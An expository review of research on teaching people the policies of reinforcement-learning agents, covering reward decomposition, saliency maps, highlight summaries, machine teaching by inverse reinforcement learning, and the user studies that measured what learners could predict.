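# Teaching people the strategy an AI has learned: demonstrations, tests, explanations and corrective feedback

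## What it means to teach a person a machine's policy

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. Training produces a policy, or strategy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may meet. Such agents play chess and Go, drive simulated cars and control robots. Their policies often work well, but people usually cannot read them. Researchers in a small field try to teach these policies to people, then test whether the learners can predict the agent's actions or act as it would.

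### A robot, a package and some mud

Most of the vocabulary fits into one example, which Lee (2024), in *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, used throughout a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University. A delivery robot stands on a grid. It has to pick up a package and bring it to a destination, and some of the squares are muddy. The state is everything about the situation that bears on the next choice: where the robot stands, whether it holds the package, where the walls and the mud are. The actions are up, down, left, right, pick up and drop. The reward function is the scoring rule. In the version that Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, worked through, each action costs 1 point, crossing mud costs 3, and visiting a recharging station earns 3.5. On a map without a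 station this comes to

reward = −1 × (number of actions) − 3 × (muddy squares crossed)

The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole trip, and training adjusts the policy towards the highest return. A policy π assigns an action to each state, π(s) = a. Some policies instead give a probability for each action.

Suppose the robot already holds the package, and the straight route to the destination takes four moves and crosses one muddy square. Leaving aside the final drop, which is scored the same on every route, the robot would lose 4 points for the moves and 3 for the mud, or 7 in total. On a dry route two moves longer it would lose 6, so it goes around. If a wall makes the dry route four moves longer than the straight one, going around would lose 8 points, so the robot drives through the mud. Someone who saw only the first trip might conclude that this robot avoids mud, and would get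 the second trip wrong. The penalties for moves and mud explain both trips, and a learner who has worked out the ratio between them can predict the robot's route on maps they have never seen. This is why Lee sets out to teach the reward function, and models the learner as someone who infers it from behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning).

### Why a trained policy is hard to read

One could write out the policy for a toy grid as a list, but even that list grows quickly. Lee got 25,600 possible demonstrations (examples of the robot acting optimally) by moving the robot, the pick-up point, the mud and the recharging station around a small grid.

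For larger problems, nobody can write the list. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes the usual solution, a neural network that approximates either the policy or the values from which the policy follows. The network takes in the state, such as the pixels of a game screen, and outputs an action or a value for each action. It computes this output using a great many numerical weights, and in general no single weight stands for "mud" or "detour". Knowing the reward function does not help much either. A chess program's reward can be as simple as a point for winning, but designers who know this exactly can still infer almost nothing from it about the program's twentieth move. The delivery robot is an easier case because a person can plan from its reward function in their head.

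Some researchers make the policy readable by expressing it as a set of rules, a decision tree or a short program. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable copy to an opaque policy, though the copy may not match the original everywhere. But a person who can read a policy has not necessarily learned it. In the human study of *ReShap* (2026), participants look at states from Atari video games with the readable policy beside them and work out which action the agent would take. This measures whether people can follow a rule they can see, whereas teaching aims to enable them to apply the rule when it is no longer shown.

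### Why anyone would want to learn one

In all of Lee's examples, someone needs to predict what a machine will do. An engineer has to certify that a delivery robot balances speed against the risk of dangerous ground, and a driver wants to know whether the autonomous car ahead will merge into a crowded lane. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) sort such uses into debugging and teaming. Debugging covers checks before release and investigations after a fault. In teaming, a person oversees an agent, receives its help or works alongside it. One example of teaming is a person working near an assembly robot in a factory. These robots often stop for safety when someone enters their workspace, and Narayan (2025) points out in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* that a worker who can anticipate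 the robot causes fewer stops.

When an agent is better at a task than people are, they may want to learn its skill. Predicting the agent is then only a means, and the teaching succeeds if people perform the task better without the agent's help. The computer scientist Donald Michie set a similar requirement for learning programs in the 1980s. The aims of prediction and skill can conflict, because a supervisor needs to foresee the agent's mistakes as well as its good moves, while a player would rather not learn the mistakes.

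### What counts as having learned it

Studies report rather different things under the word "understanding". These are the main outcomes:

| Outcome | What the learner does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Names the agent's next move in a given state | Learners may guess it; one move reveals little of a long plan |
| Whole path | Draws the agent's full route in a new situation | Some wrong answers are nearly right, so a right-or-wrong mark is coarse |
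| Unaided performance | Does the task alone, for a score | People may do well without having learned anything from the agent |
| Transfer | Does a task that differs from the training task | Results depend on how different the new task is |
| Retention | Takes a test after a delay | Some participants do not come back |
| Self-rated understanding | Rates their own grasp, usually from 1 to 5 | Ratings may not match performance |

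Gyevnar and Towers add a few more, such as naming the agent's goal or saying what would have to change in the state for the agent to act differently. They also recommend a comparison group that receives no explanation, since some questions turn out to be easy without one. The outcomes overlap. For example, drawing a route on a new map is already a form of near transfer (applying a skill to unseen but similar tasks), as opposed to far transfer (applying it in a very different domain).

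Marking a path only right or wrong doesn't show how bad a mistake is, so the usual score is regret, which is the return of the best path minus the return of the learner's path. A perfect answer has a regret of zero. On the first map above, the best route has a return of −6. A learner who draws the route through the mud gets −7, so the regret is −6 − (−7) = 1. On the second map, the best return is −7, and a learner who thinks the robot always avoids mud draws the long detour for −8, which is also a regret of 1. If a dry route and a muddy route are equally long and the learner picks the muddy one, the regret is 3.

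Published regrets look smaller because Lee rescales the weights so that their squares sum to one. Dividing the weights by √(3² + 3.5² + 1²), about 4.72, makes the penalty 0.21 for a step and 0.64 for a mud crossing. An average regret of 0.64 in the delivery task is as bad as one needless mud crossing per test. Lee also considered dividing the regret by the total penalty of the best route. A needless crossing would then score 0.60 if the best route's penalty equals that of five steps, and 0.43 if it equals that of seven. Lee decided against this, reasoning that the same mistake reflects the same misunderstanding on either route.

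### Doing well on one measure and badly on another

The clearest case is an experiment in Lee's thesis with 204 people, 68 in each of three groups. The first group saw a bar chart of the agent's reward weights with the exact numbers, and the chart stayed on the screen during the final test. The second had to infer the weights from demonstrations, with practice tests and corrections. The third got both. Everyone then drew the agent's path on six new maps in each of two tasks, the delivery task and a harder one in which the agent can fetch a skateboard that reduces the penalty for later moves.

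People who saw only the numerical weights rated their understanding higher than those who learned from demonstrations and tests (4.21 against 3.65 out of 5), but their average regret was also higher (0.66 against 0.24). They had all the information they needed but could not turn the weights into routes. Most of the gap in regret came from the skateboard task (1.07 against 0.33). In the delivery task, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

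The experiment does not settle which kind of explanation is better. The numbers-only group went straight from an information page to the ratings and the test, with no examples or practice, so the amount of teaching differed as well as its form. They also rated themselves before the test, and might have given lower ratings after it. Lee also notes that an earlier study by Sanneman and Shah found the opposite ranking, with reward weights working better than a set of demonstrations in both of its tasks. The experiment does establish that people can rate themselves highly and still predict poorly.

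Knowing an agent's next action can reveal little about the rest of its policy. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman with four different goals (eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible) and asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. Participants chose correctly 28.7% of the time when they read a plain description of the agent's next action, compared with 25% for guessing, and 53.0% of the time when they watched a short video of the agent in a similar situation. They rated their understanding almost equally in the two cases, at 3.50 and 3.56 out of 5. Each person answered only four questions per type of explanation, and several said the task confused them, so the exact percentages are imprecise,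 but the gap between the two explanations is too large for this to matter much.

How well someone does a task with a machine's help is also a poor guide to how well they will do it alone. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, had people finish a game of Othello with a chat assistant that knew the best move, and then play two similar endgames without it. One participant opened with "Where?!", followed with "now?" four times, and won with 33 of the 64 discs after a 68-second conversation, but averaged 24 alone. Another asked about general principles and lost badly with the assistant, holding 19 discs, but averaged 36 alone, which tied for the best result in the study. Li and colleagues picked these two as extreme cases, but assisted and unassisted scores also correlated negatively across 97 players (−0.307). The correlation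 cannot show that asking for moves made people play worse alone, since people who ask for them may care less about the game to begin with.

Experiments with a comparison group add to the worry that AI help can leave people less able to work alone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who lost access to an AI after 10 to 15 minutes of arithmetic or reading exercises did worse, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. The effect seems to depend on the form of the help. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a trial in high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues. Unrestricted AI help raised students' practice scores but lowered their later unaided scores, while a tutor designed to guide them step by step avoided most of the harm.

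Studies of policy teaching leave out retention more often than any other outcome. Narayan is an exception. All 39 participants learned from the same demonstrations but answered different kinds of practice question. Some only predicted the robot's path, some also explained their prediction, and some had to find and correct the error in a wrong path. Thirty came back for a second test 24 to 36 hours later. The groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the two tests and the prediction-only group did worse, which the thesis presents as a sign of better retention. But with 8 to 12 people per group, the differences were well within what chance would produce (p = 0.59 for correct paths, p = 0.23 for regret).

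### Ideas from the classroom

Much of this work borrows from education research, and a few of its concepts come up again and again.

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development is the range of tasks that a learner can do with the right help but not alone. Learning is supposed to go best there. For the delivery robot, a map on which mud, distance and recharging almost balance out is too hard for a newcomer, while a map on which avoiding the mud has no drawback teaches nothing to someone who already knows the ratio. According to Lee, the language app Duolingo defines the zone as questions that the user has an 81% chance of getting right.

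Scaffolding is support that lets a learner manage a task in steps, for instance by simplifying it at first and then raising the difficulty. The two maps from earlier are a small example. When the robot takes a two-move detour, the learner can infer that it treats mud as at least as bad as two extra moves. When it later refuses a four-move detour, the learner can add that mud is at most as bad as four. Each map gives the learner one new bound, so they don't have to find the exact value of three all at once.

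The testing effect is the finding that being tested improves learning, probably because recalling something strengthens the memory of it. A teacher who spends part of the lesson on questions should therefore get better results than one who spends all of it on examples. The effect also complicates experiments in which only one group answers practice questions, as in Lee's comparison, because the questions may account for part of the difference between the groups.

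Cognitive load is the mental effort a task demands of a learner, whose capacity is limited. Too much information can overwhelm people even when all of it is relevant. Lee cites an experiment on a simple formula for apartment prices in which people who saw all eight of its factors predicted its output worse than people who saw a version with two. But low effort doesn't guarantee good learning. Lee's numbers-only group found the learning less frustrating, confusing and taxing than the group that worked through demonstrations and tests, but predicted the robot's behavior far worse. Self-reports of effort are also imprecise. Narayan asked participants whether "learning the game strategy was taxing" and found no reliable difference between the groups, although two of them also had to write explanations. Some of those explanations were very short or made no sense, so some participants may not have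 made the extra effort.

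## Explaining single moves in a strategy game

An obvious way to teach people an agent's policy is to show and explain its moves one at a time, in the hope that they will come to understand the whole policy. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tried this at Oregon State University with 124 people who had never taken an AI course (*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2020).

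### The game and the two explanations

The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants, which hold forts, towns, cities and other tanks, some friendly and some hostile. At each decision point the tank must attack one of these objects. It gains points when enemies take damage and loses points when it or its allies do. After destroying something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health, and the game ends when its health runs out. A big enemy fort is worth more points than a small one but does more damage to the tank, so the agent has to weigh points now against survival later.

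The agent played 30,000 training games and learned to estimate the future score, Q(s, a), that it would get from each attack a in state s. It then picks the attack with the highest estimate. A single number gives no hint of the reasons behind it, so the researchers split the reward into six types: damaging and destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. They trained a separate small network for each type, and the agent adds up the results:

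Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

Reward bars show these parts as a bar chart for each possible attack. Suppose the agent expects an attack on a big fort to bring 60 points for damage to enemy forts, 30 for destroying them and −40 for harm to friendly forts, or 50 in total. For a small fort it expects 25, 30 and −15, or 40 in total. The bars show that the agent attacks the big fort because the extra 35 points for damage outweigh the extra 25-point penalty for harm to friendly forts.

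Saliency maps mark the parts of the input to which the network responds. To make one, the researchers' program changes one property of one object, for instance by lowering a fort's health by 30% or turning it from an enemy into a friend, and recomputes the estimate. The saliency of that object is the size of the change:

saliency = |Q(changed state, a) − Q(s, a)|

If the estimate drops from 60 to 42, the saliency is 18, and the fort appears brighter than an object whose health hardly matters. Because the formula keeps only the size of the change, the viewer can't tell from the map whether low health makes a fort a better target or a worse one.

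### Four groups and two tests

The researchers split participants into four groups of about 31 people. One group saw no explanations, one saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, and one saw both. Everyone went through the same 14 decision points. At each one, participants clicked on the object on the map that they expected the agent to attack and wrote down why. They then saw the agent's actual move, along with any explanation their group received. Because the map had four quadrants, random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

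At the end, participants described in their own words how the agent made its decisions. The researchers used these descriptions to score each person's mental model, or understanding of how the agent works. They gave 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added 5 or 10 points for subtler observations and deducted up to 15 for misconceptions, such as the belief that the tank tries to preserve itself.

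Only the group given both explanations scored significantly higher than the group given none (p = 0.005). The published variances imply a gap of about 23 points, with a standard deviation of about 31 points within the groups. Either explanation alone may still help, since a study with groups this size can easily miss a modest gain. When Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who didn't, those who saw them scored higher (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave a weaker result (p = 0.086).

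The scoring may also have favoured the bars a little. The tutorial introduced them as the AI's prediction of its future score, and 36 of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score had seen the bars. Some of their 25-point awards for that answer may reflect the tutorial more than any insight into the agent.

But the bars also revealed a flaw in the agent that participants hadn't been told about. During training, the agent sometimes made random moves, including attacks on its own allies, and its estimates included the expected losses from these accidents. After training it stopped making random moves, yet it still predicted heavy losses from harming friends, even when attacking an enemy. An engineer would want to find this flaw, but only eight of the 62 people who saw reward bars noticed it, and no one without the bars did.

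### The cost of seeing everything

The combined explanation took a lot of effort to use. At every decision point, its viewers took longer than the control group's time plus the extra time that saliency maps and reward bars each added on their own. They also reported more time pressure than the same kind of sum predicted (p = 0.015). In a conference version of the study, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), people in this group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times in the other three groups combined.

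This is partly because the combined group had more to read than the two separate explanations put together. It could look at four rows of saliency maps, while the saliency-only group had one. People who saw the reward bars, with or without maps, also rated the task as more mentally demanding than people who saw only maps (p = 0.007).

### Predicting the next attack

The combined group's better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. At three of the 14 decision points (the sixth, ninth and eleventh), this group had the lowest accuracy and the control group, which received no explanation, had the highest. At the sixth, one person in the control group correctly picked the enemy with the least health, for that reason alone. Someone in the combined group considered the tank's own health, then whether each target was a friend or an enemy, then the targets' health, and chose wrongly.

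The bars did help at all three decision points with enemy tanks, where the two groups that saw them did better than the others. None of the six reward types covered enemy tanks, so the agent ignored a tank unless it was the only enemy on the map. Many participants expected it to rescue a friendly city from an enemy tank, as a person might, and at one such decision point 77% predicted wrongly. At two other decision points, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than guessing.

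These last two decisions also show a problem with the mental-model score. A participant earned points for writing that the agent prefers large, healthy targets, but anyone who applied that rule would have predicted both decisions incorrectly. Participants could therefore get a full score without describing the agent precisely enough to predict its decisions. People who do have a precise mental model seem to predict well from it. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,250 people, in which those whose mental model fully matched the algorithm predicted its behavior with 97.5% accuracy. But only 11% of participants had a model that matched fully or closely.

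Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that any group's predictions improved over the session, even though everyone saw the right answer after each attempt. Participants may still have learned something, because the decision points came in a fixed order and differed enormously in difficulty, and harder ones late in the session could have hidden some progress.

### Explanations of priorities and goals

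Reward bars look better when the test asks directly about an agent's priorities. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained driving agents and Ms. Pacman agents with different preferences and asked people to rank what each agent cared about. They analysed answers from 127 people for driving and 159 for Ms. Pacman. In both, people who saw reward bars did significantly better. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people with bars got 44% or 55% right, depending on how the researchers had selected the scenes, while people who watched videos without bars got 18% or 26%. Septon and colleagues concede that the bars may have suited the task too well, since a chart of expected rewards nearly shows the answer.

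Saliency maps did badly in the Ms. Pacman experiment by Towers and colleagues, in which people tried to identify an agent's goal. The researchers took 20 game situations, generated an explanation for each of the four agents in each situation, and collected five answers to every resulting question. Each participant used all four kinds of explanation, in random order:

| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct goal |
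|---|---|---|
| Video | The agent acting in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Reward forecast | Expected rewards over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% |
| Action description | The next action in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | The parts of the screen that most influence the next action | 22.5% |

Guessing would give 25%, so the saliency map did not help. For each of the four goals, the most common answer from people who saw the map was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and networks treat different features as important for a given goal. Participants did not seem to notice the problem. They felt confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, but only 24% of those answers were right.

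The reward forecast splits the predicted score by time, while Anderson's bars split it by type. It worked mainly for the agent trying to lose a life (50.5% correct), because that was the only goal with negative rewards and people could recognise it from the minus sign. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance. Even with the video, people had trouble telling apart goals that produce similar behaviour. They recognised the agent that hunted energy pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but the one that ate dots only 40.5%. As in the human study of *ReShap*, people could still see the explanation while they answered.

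### A cooking partner that announces its next task

A person working alongside an agent has much less time to study an explanation. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) used Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which a person and an agent make and serve onion soup together. The agent has two levels. A manager policy picks one of twelve subtasks, such as fetching an onion or serving the soup, and a worker policy carries it out. The researchers turned the manager's choices into short announcements using fixed templates, without a language model. The agent made these announcements at least six seconds apart, for example when the person stood in its way or when it switched to a new subtask.

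Of the 38 participants, 14 played without announcements, 14 read them at the bottom of the screen and 10 heard them. Each person played four games of 80 seconds. Teams without announcements averaged 125 points and teams with them 114, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Scores rose faster with announcements, by 9.3 points per game against 4.6, but this difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.087). If the reported scores are averages over the four games, these trends would put the teams with announcements about 18 points behind in the first game and 4 behind in the last, so they may just have been catching up. With so few people, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects on performance.

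People who heard the agent's announcements rated their bond with it clearly lower, at 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, than those who read the same messages (4.3) or got none (4.7). Fernandes and Sardinha attribute this to the agent's policy. Its manager chooses a subtask afresh at every time step, so the agent could announce one subtask and do another a moment later. Some people who got written messages also noticed this, but others overlooked the text for most of the session. The quality of the synthetic voice, which varied between browsers, may also have affected the ratings. An announcement that is true when the agent makes it is of little use for planning if the agent can drop the subtask immediately. The researchers measured teamwork and opinions of the agent, but did not test whether anyone had learned its policy.

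### From explanation to education

The Oregon State team changed its approach after the tank experiment. In a 2021 retrospective, *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues concluded that no single explanation suits every person and situation. They first suspected that the problem lay in the agent, which had no model of how the game would unfold and so gave people little to build a coherent picture from. So they built a new agent that plans ahead in a version of the strategy game StarCraft II, and showed people the tree of futures it had considered. In a small comparison, 11 people who saw the tree made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, while 11 people without the look-ahead made 20.

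Participants still had to invent their own way of studying the agent, so the team gave them a procedure adapted from the after-action review, which the US Army uses to learn from exercises. Participants say what they think should happen over the next few rounds, watch, describe what happened and why, and suggest what the agent should have done differently. In an experiment where everyone had the same explanations, people who followed this procedure reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for people who didn't. They also found more of the agent's ten known reasoning flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. Dodge and colleagues now regard explaining an AI as a kind of education, but their experiment tested people on finding faults, which is a different skill from predicting the agent or playing as it would. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL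 Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose scoring explanations by how well they help a language-model coding agent repair a broken agent, but they have not yet run the benchmark.

An explanation of a move does not by itself give the learner practice or correction. In the tank experiment, all participants, including the control group, practiced by answering prediction questions. Someone who wrongly expected the tank to defend a city then saw what it attacked instead, and could compare the two choices if they were shown reward bars. But they had to find their own mistake among 24 bars, and the next map did not depend on whether they had found it.

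## A delivery robot that chooses which examples to show

A teacher can show an agent in action and let the learner work out its policy, instead of explaining each move. The teacher has to choose which scenes to show, because an agent encounters far more situations than anyone would want to watch.

### Showing the moments that matter

A simple rule is to show the moments when the agent's choice matters most. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used this rule to summarise agents that play Ms. Pacman. Their program defines the importance of a state as the gap between the best and the worst action available there:

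I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is again the future score the agent expects after taking action a in state s. Suppose at an empty junction the agent expects 900 points if it goes left, 890 if it goes right and 885 if it goes up. The importance is 15, and a viewer would learn little from the scene. If a ghost is waiting on the right, the estimate for going right may drop to 300. The importance is then 600, and the scene shows whether the agent can escape.

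The program selects the five most important clips from 50 simulated games. Each clip covers 40 time steps, so the viewer also sees what led to the choice and what resulted from it. Because the most important moments can all look alike, a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. This lets less important scenes stay in the summary if they are different enough.

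Amir and Amir trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents' average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents without seeing their scores, chose one to play on their behalf, and earned 10 cents each time they chose the better one. In an experiment with 40 people, the odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first five clips of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best one took more risks early on. In a second experiment, with 48 people, the more diverse summaries helped further with the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents.

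These participants judged which agent was better and did not have to predict what either would do. The importance measure also has weaknesses that Amir and Amir acknowledge. It relies on the agent's own estimates, so it may miss dangerous states if the agent is badly trained. It also depends on the worst available action, even if no sensible agent would choose it. A car can swerve off the road at any moment, so nearly every second on a motorway could count as important.

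Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed a similar idea to help people decide when to take control from a robot. They train the policy to act as randomly as it can without giving up much reward. Where the choice hardly matters, the policy spreads its probability over many actions. In a critical state, it puts nearly all the probability on a few actions, because a random action would be much worse than the best one. The user reviews what the robot does in critical states before approving it. When a situation later seems critical to the user, they can leave the robot in control if they remember the situation from the review. If it was not in the review, the policy does not treat it as critical, and the user should take over.

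Both methods choose scenes without considering what the viewer already believes, although later researchers have fitted summaries to individual users. A large gap also shows only that a choice matters, not how the agent weighs one thing against another. A close decision can be more useful for showing this. For example, the delivery robot loses 6 points instead of 7 when it drives around the mud. The difference is small, but the choice reveals something about the size of the penalty for mud.

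### Ruling out reward functions

Machine teaching starts from a model of how the learner learns and searches for examples that would lead that learner to the right answer. *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* defines the goal as teaching the correct policy with the least effort, such as the fewest examples. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this approach to people. They assume that learners know the rules of the game and which features earn or lose points, but not the weight of each feature. The learner treats every demonstration as the robot's best route and rejects any weights under which another route would have been better.

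Each comparison between the robot's route and an alternative gives one inequality:

w · (μ_robot − μ_alternative) ≥ 0

w is the list of weights, and μ counts how often each feature occurs on a route. For longer tasks, later events can count for less. The inequality means that the robot's route must score at least as well as the alternative. It cuts the space of all possible weights along a plane and keeps one side, which is why the researchers call it a half-space constraint.

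The two mud maps show how this works. Write the features in the order mud, recharging, steps. On the first map, the direct route takes four steps and crosses one muddy square, so its counts are (1, 0, 4). The robot takes a dry route of six steps, with counts (0, 0, 6). The difference is (−1, 0, 2), which gives

−w_mud + 2 w_step ≥ 0, or w_mud ≤ 2 w_step

If a step is worth −1, mud is worth −2 or less. Crossing it must therefore cost at least as much as two steps.

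The second map has two patches of mud, which make the dry route four steps longer than the direct one. The robot takes the direct route, which crosses only one patch. If that route crossed both, the robot would lose 6 points to the mud but only 4 to the detour's extra steps, so it would take the detour. The direct route's counts are (1, 0, 4), the detour's are (0, 0, 8), and the difference is (1, 0, −4). This gives w_mud ≥ 4 w_step, so the penalty for mud is at most the penalty for four steps.

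The true cost is three, and the learner now knows that it is between two and four. Maps of this kind cannot narrow the range further, because two routes between the same squares of a grid always differ by an even number of steps. But the learner doesn't need a narrower range to predict the robot on such maps, since a cost of 2.5 or 3.5 would lead to the same routes.

The set of weights that would all produce the behaviour seen so far is called the behaviour equivalence class:

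BEC(D) = all weights w for which every demonstration in D is still optimal

Doubling all the weights does not change the robot's behaviour, so Lee and colleagues fix the weights' overall size. In the later version of their method, the possible weights for three features then form the surface of a sphere. Each demonstration rules out part of this surface, and the remaining area measures the learner's uncertainty. A demonstration that leaves a small area is informative, at least to a learner who draws every possible conclusion from it.

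### When the most informative examples don't teach best

Brown and Niekum's Set Cover Optimal Teaching algorithm picks a small set of demonstrations from which such an ideal learner can infer all the constraints. Lee and colleagues suspected that people would find these demonstrations hard to understand, and tested this in two online experiments with 54 and 108 people. Participants watched an agent play three small grid games: versions of the delivery and skateboard tasks, and one in which it chose between two goals with different rewards. Plain shapes and colours replaced the pictures so that participants could not rely on prior beliefs, such as those about mud. After each game's demonstrations, participants drew the agent's route on six new maps, and a route counted as correct only if it earned the highest possible reward.

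In the first experiment, everyone saw two or three demonstrations per game. People who saw the most informative demonstrations got 61% of the routes right, compared with 65% for the moderately informative ones and 67% for the least informative. With 18 people per group, these differences could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign of the advantage that the model predicted. People also tended to rate the most informative demonstrations as the least informative. Lee and colleagues think that two or three demonstrations were too few for human learners, who may need some demonstrations that are redundant in theory.

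The second experiment used five demonstrations per game. One group saw them from easy to hard (scaffolding), another from hard to easy, and a third saw only hard ones. The order made almost no difference. Both orders led to 89% correct on easy tests and 69% on medium ones. On hard tests, people who had seen only hard examples got 46% correct, compared with 34% for those who had worked up from easy ones, though the difference was only just significant.

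The look of the maps had a clearer effect. For half the participants, the researchers chose maps without irrelevant clutter and made each one resemble the last, so that it would be easier to notice a change in the robot's route and the patch of mud that caused it. These participants got 45% of the hard tests right, compared with 31% for those who saw cluttered, dissimilar maps. But the participants who saw the similar maps also found the demonstrations more puzzling. They couldn't replay earlier videos, and some thought the agent had behaved differently on the same map. Lee later analysed the games separately and found that the benefits of similar maps and of hard examples were significant only in the skateboard game.

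Participants' comments suggest that some imitated the examples instead of inferring rewards. One described "memorising the patterns of each level/stage" and matching the movements. Two people independently sorted the comments, and each judged that more than half described weighing up rewards, 15% to 20% described imitation and the rest were unclear. Imitation would explain why hard examples helped with hard tests, which look similar to those examples. The tutorial may have led more people to infer rewards, because it explained that the score was a weighted sum of certain features.

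The area measure did better as a guide to test difficulty. If many different weights lead to the same route, a learner with a rough idea of the weights will probably predict it, but if only a narrow range does, the learner needs to know the weights precisely. Across both experiments, participants got 89% of the easy tests right, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones, and their confidence fell in the same order.

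One exception was quitting a game, which the agent could do when finishing would lower its score. Many weights are consistent with quitting, so the measure rated it as easy to predict. People in pilot tests found it difficult, apparently because they looked for the best way to finish without considering whether finishing was worthwhile. The researchers considered such problems when filtering the demonstrations and tests by hand, so the measure's good results may partly reflect the researchers' own judgement.

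### Choosing examples that contradict expectations

The 2021 method also compared the robot's route with alternatives that nobody would expect. It generated them by changing one action and letting the robot behave optimally from then on. On the map with two patches of mud, one such alternative starts along the detour, then turns back and crosses the mud. No set of weights would produce that route, and a learner who has just seen the robot avoid mud is more likely to expect the full detour.

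Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore based the comparison on what the learner probably expects. Their program models the weights that the learner might believe in and samples from those possible beliefs. For every available map, it compares the route predicted by each sampled belief with the robot's actual route. It then shows the demonstration that would reduce the learner's uncertainty the most, updates the model and repeats the process.

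Suppose the learner has seen the first detour, and the program samples three beliefs, in which mud is as bad as 2.5, 5 and 10 steps. On another map with a two-step detour, the robot goes around the mud, as all three beliefs predict, so the learner gains nothing. On the map with two patches, the beliefs of 5 and 10 predict a four-step detour, but the robot drives straight through. This demonstration contradicts two of the three beliefs, so the program shows it next.

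The same calculation estimates how hard a test will be for a particular learner. The test is easier when more of the learner's possible beliefs lead to the correct route. In the example, all three beliefs lead to the correct route on the map with the two-step detour, but only one does on the map with two patches. The area alone can be a misleading measure of difficulty, because a route may be compatible with many weights and still be hard to predict if the learner has other weights in mind.

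Lee and colleagues also introduced the features in stages, which they call feature scaffolding. The robot's behaviour depends only on the ratios between weights, so a demonstration has to compare at least two features. The delivery lesson first compares mud with steps, then recharging with steps, and finally combines all three. The reward for recharging equals the penalty for 3.5 steps, so the robot makes a two-step detour to recharge but not a four-step one. It will also cross one muddy square to recharge if this adds no steps, which a learner could not work out from the penalty for mud alone.

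To test both ideas, the researchers divided 216 people into four groups of 54, and later excluded four outliers with very poor test results. Some groups got demonstrations chosen by the 2021 method and others got ones chosen against the learner's expected beliefs, with or without feature scaffolding. The three games were delivery, skateboard and a new one with two kinds of costly tile. Every group saw the same number of demonstrations in each game, five or seven, and ended with the same remaining area, so in theory all received the same information. Participants could now replay the videos.

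| How the program chose demonstrations | Features in steps | Easy tests correct | Hard tests correct | All tests correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | No | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| 2021 method | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Against expected beliefs | No | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Against expected beliefs | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Choosing examples based on what participants were expected to believe made no significant overall difference to test performance (p = 0.49). It raised performance on hard tests from 37% to 44%, but lowered it on easy tests from 90% to 83%. Participants shown these examples also reported more mental effort, replayed the demonstrations slightly more often and took longer over the tests. Feature scaffolding had no significant effect on test results or reported effort. Lee and colleagues suggest that three features may be too few for scaffolding to matter.

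Of the four groups, the one that got surprising examples without feature scaffolding accounted for the whole drop on easy tests. The group that got both techniques did as well as any other on easy tests and scored highest on hard ones. Introducing features gradually may therefore have helped learners follow a sequence that was otherwise too abrupt. This is uncertain because the two groups' demonstrations also differed in other ways. To make the unscaffolded lesson as long as the others, the researchers had the program choose less informative examples in two of the games. The group with both techniques also reported the most mental effort.

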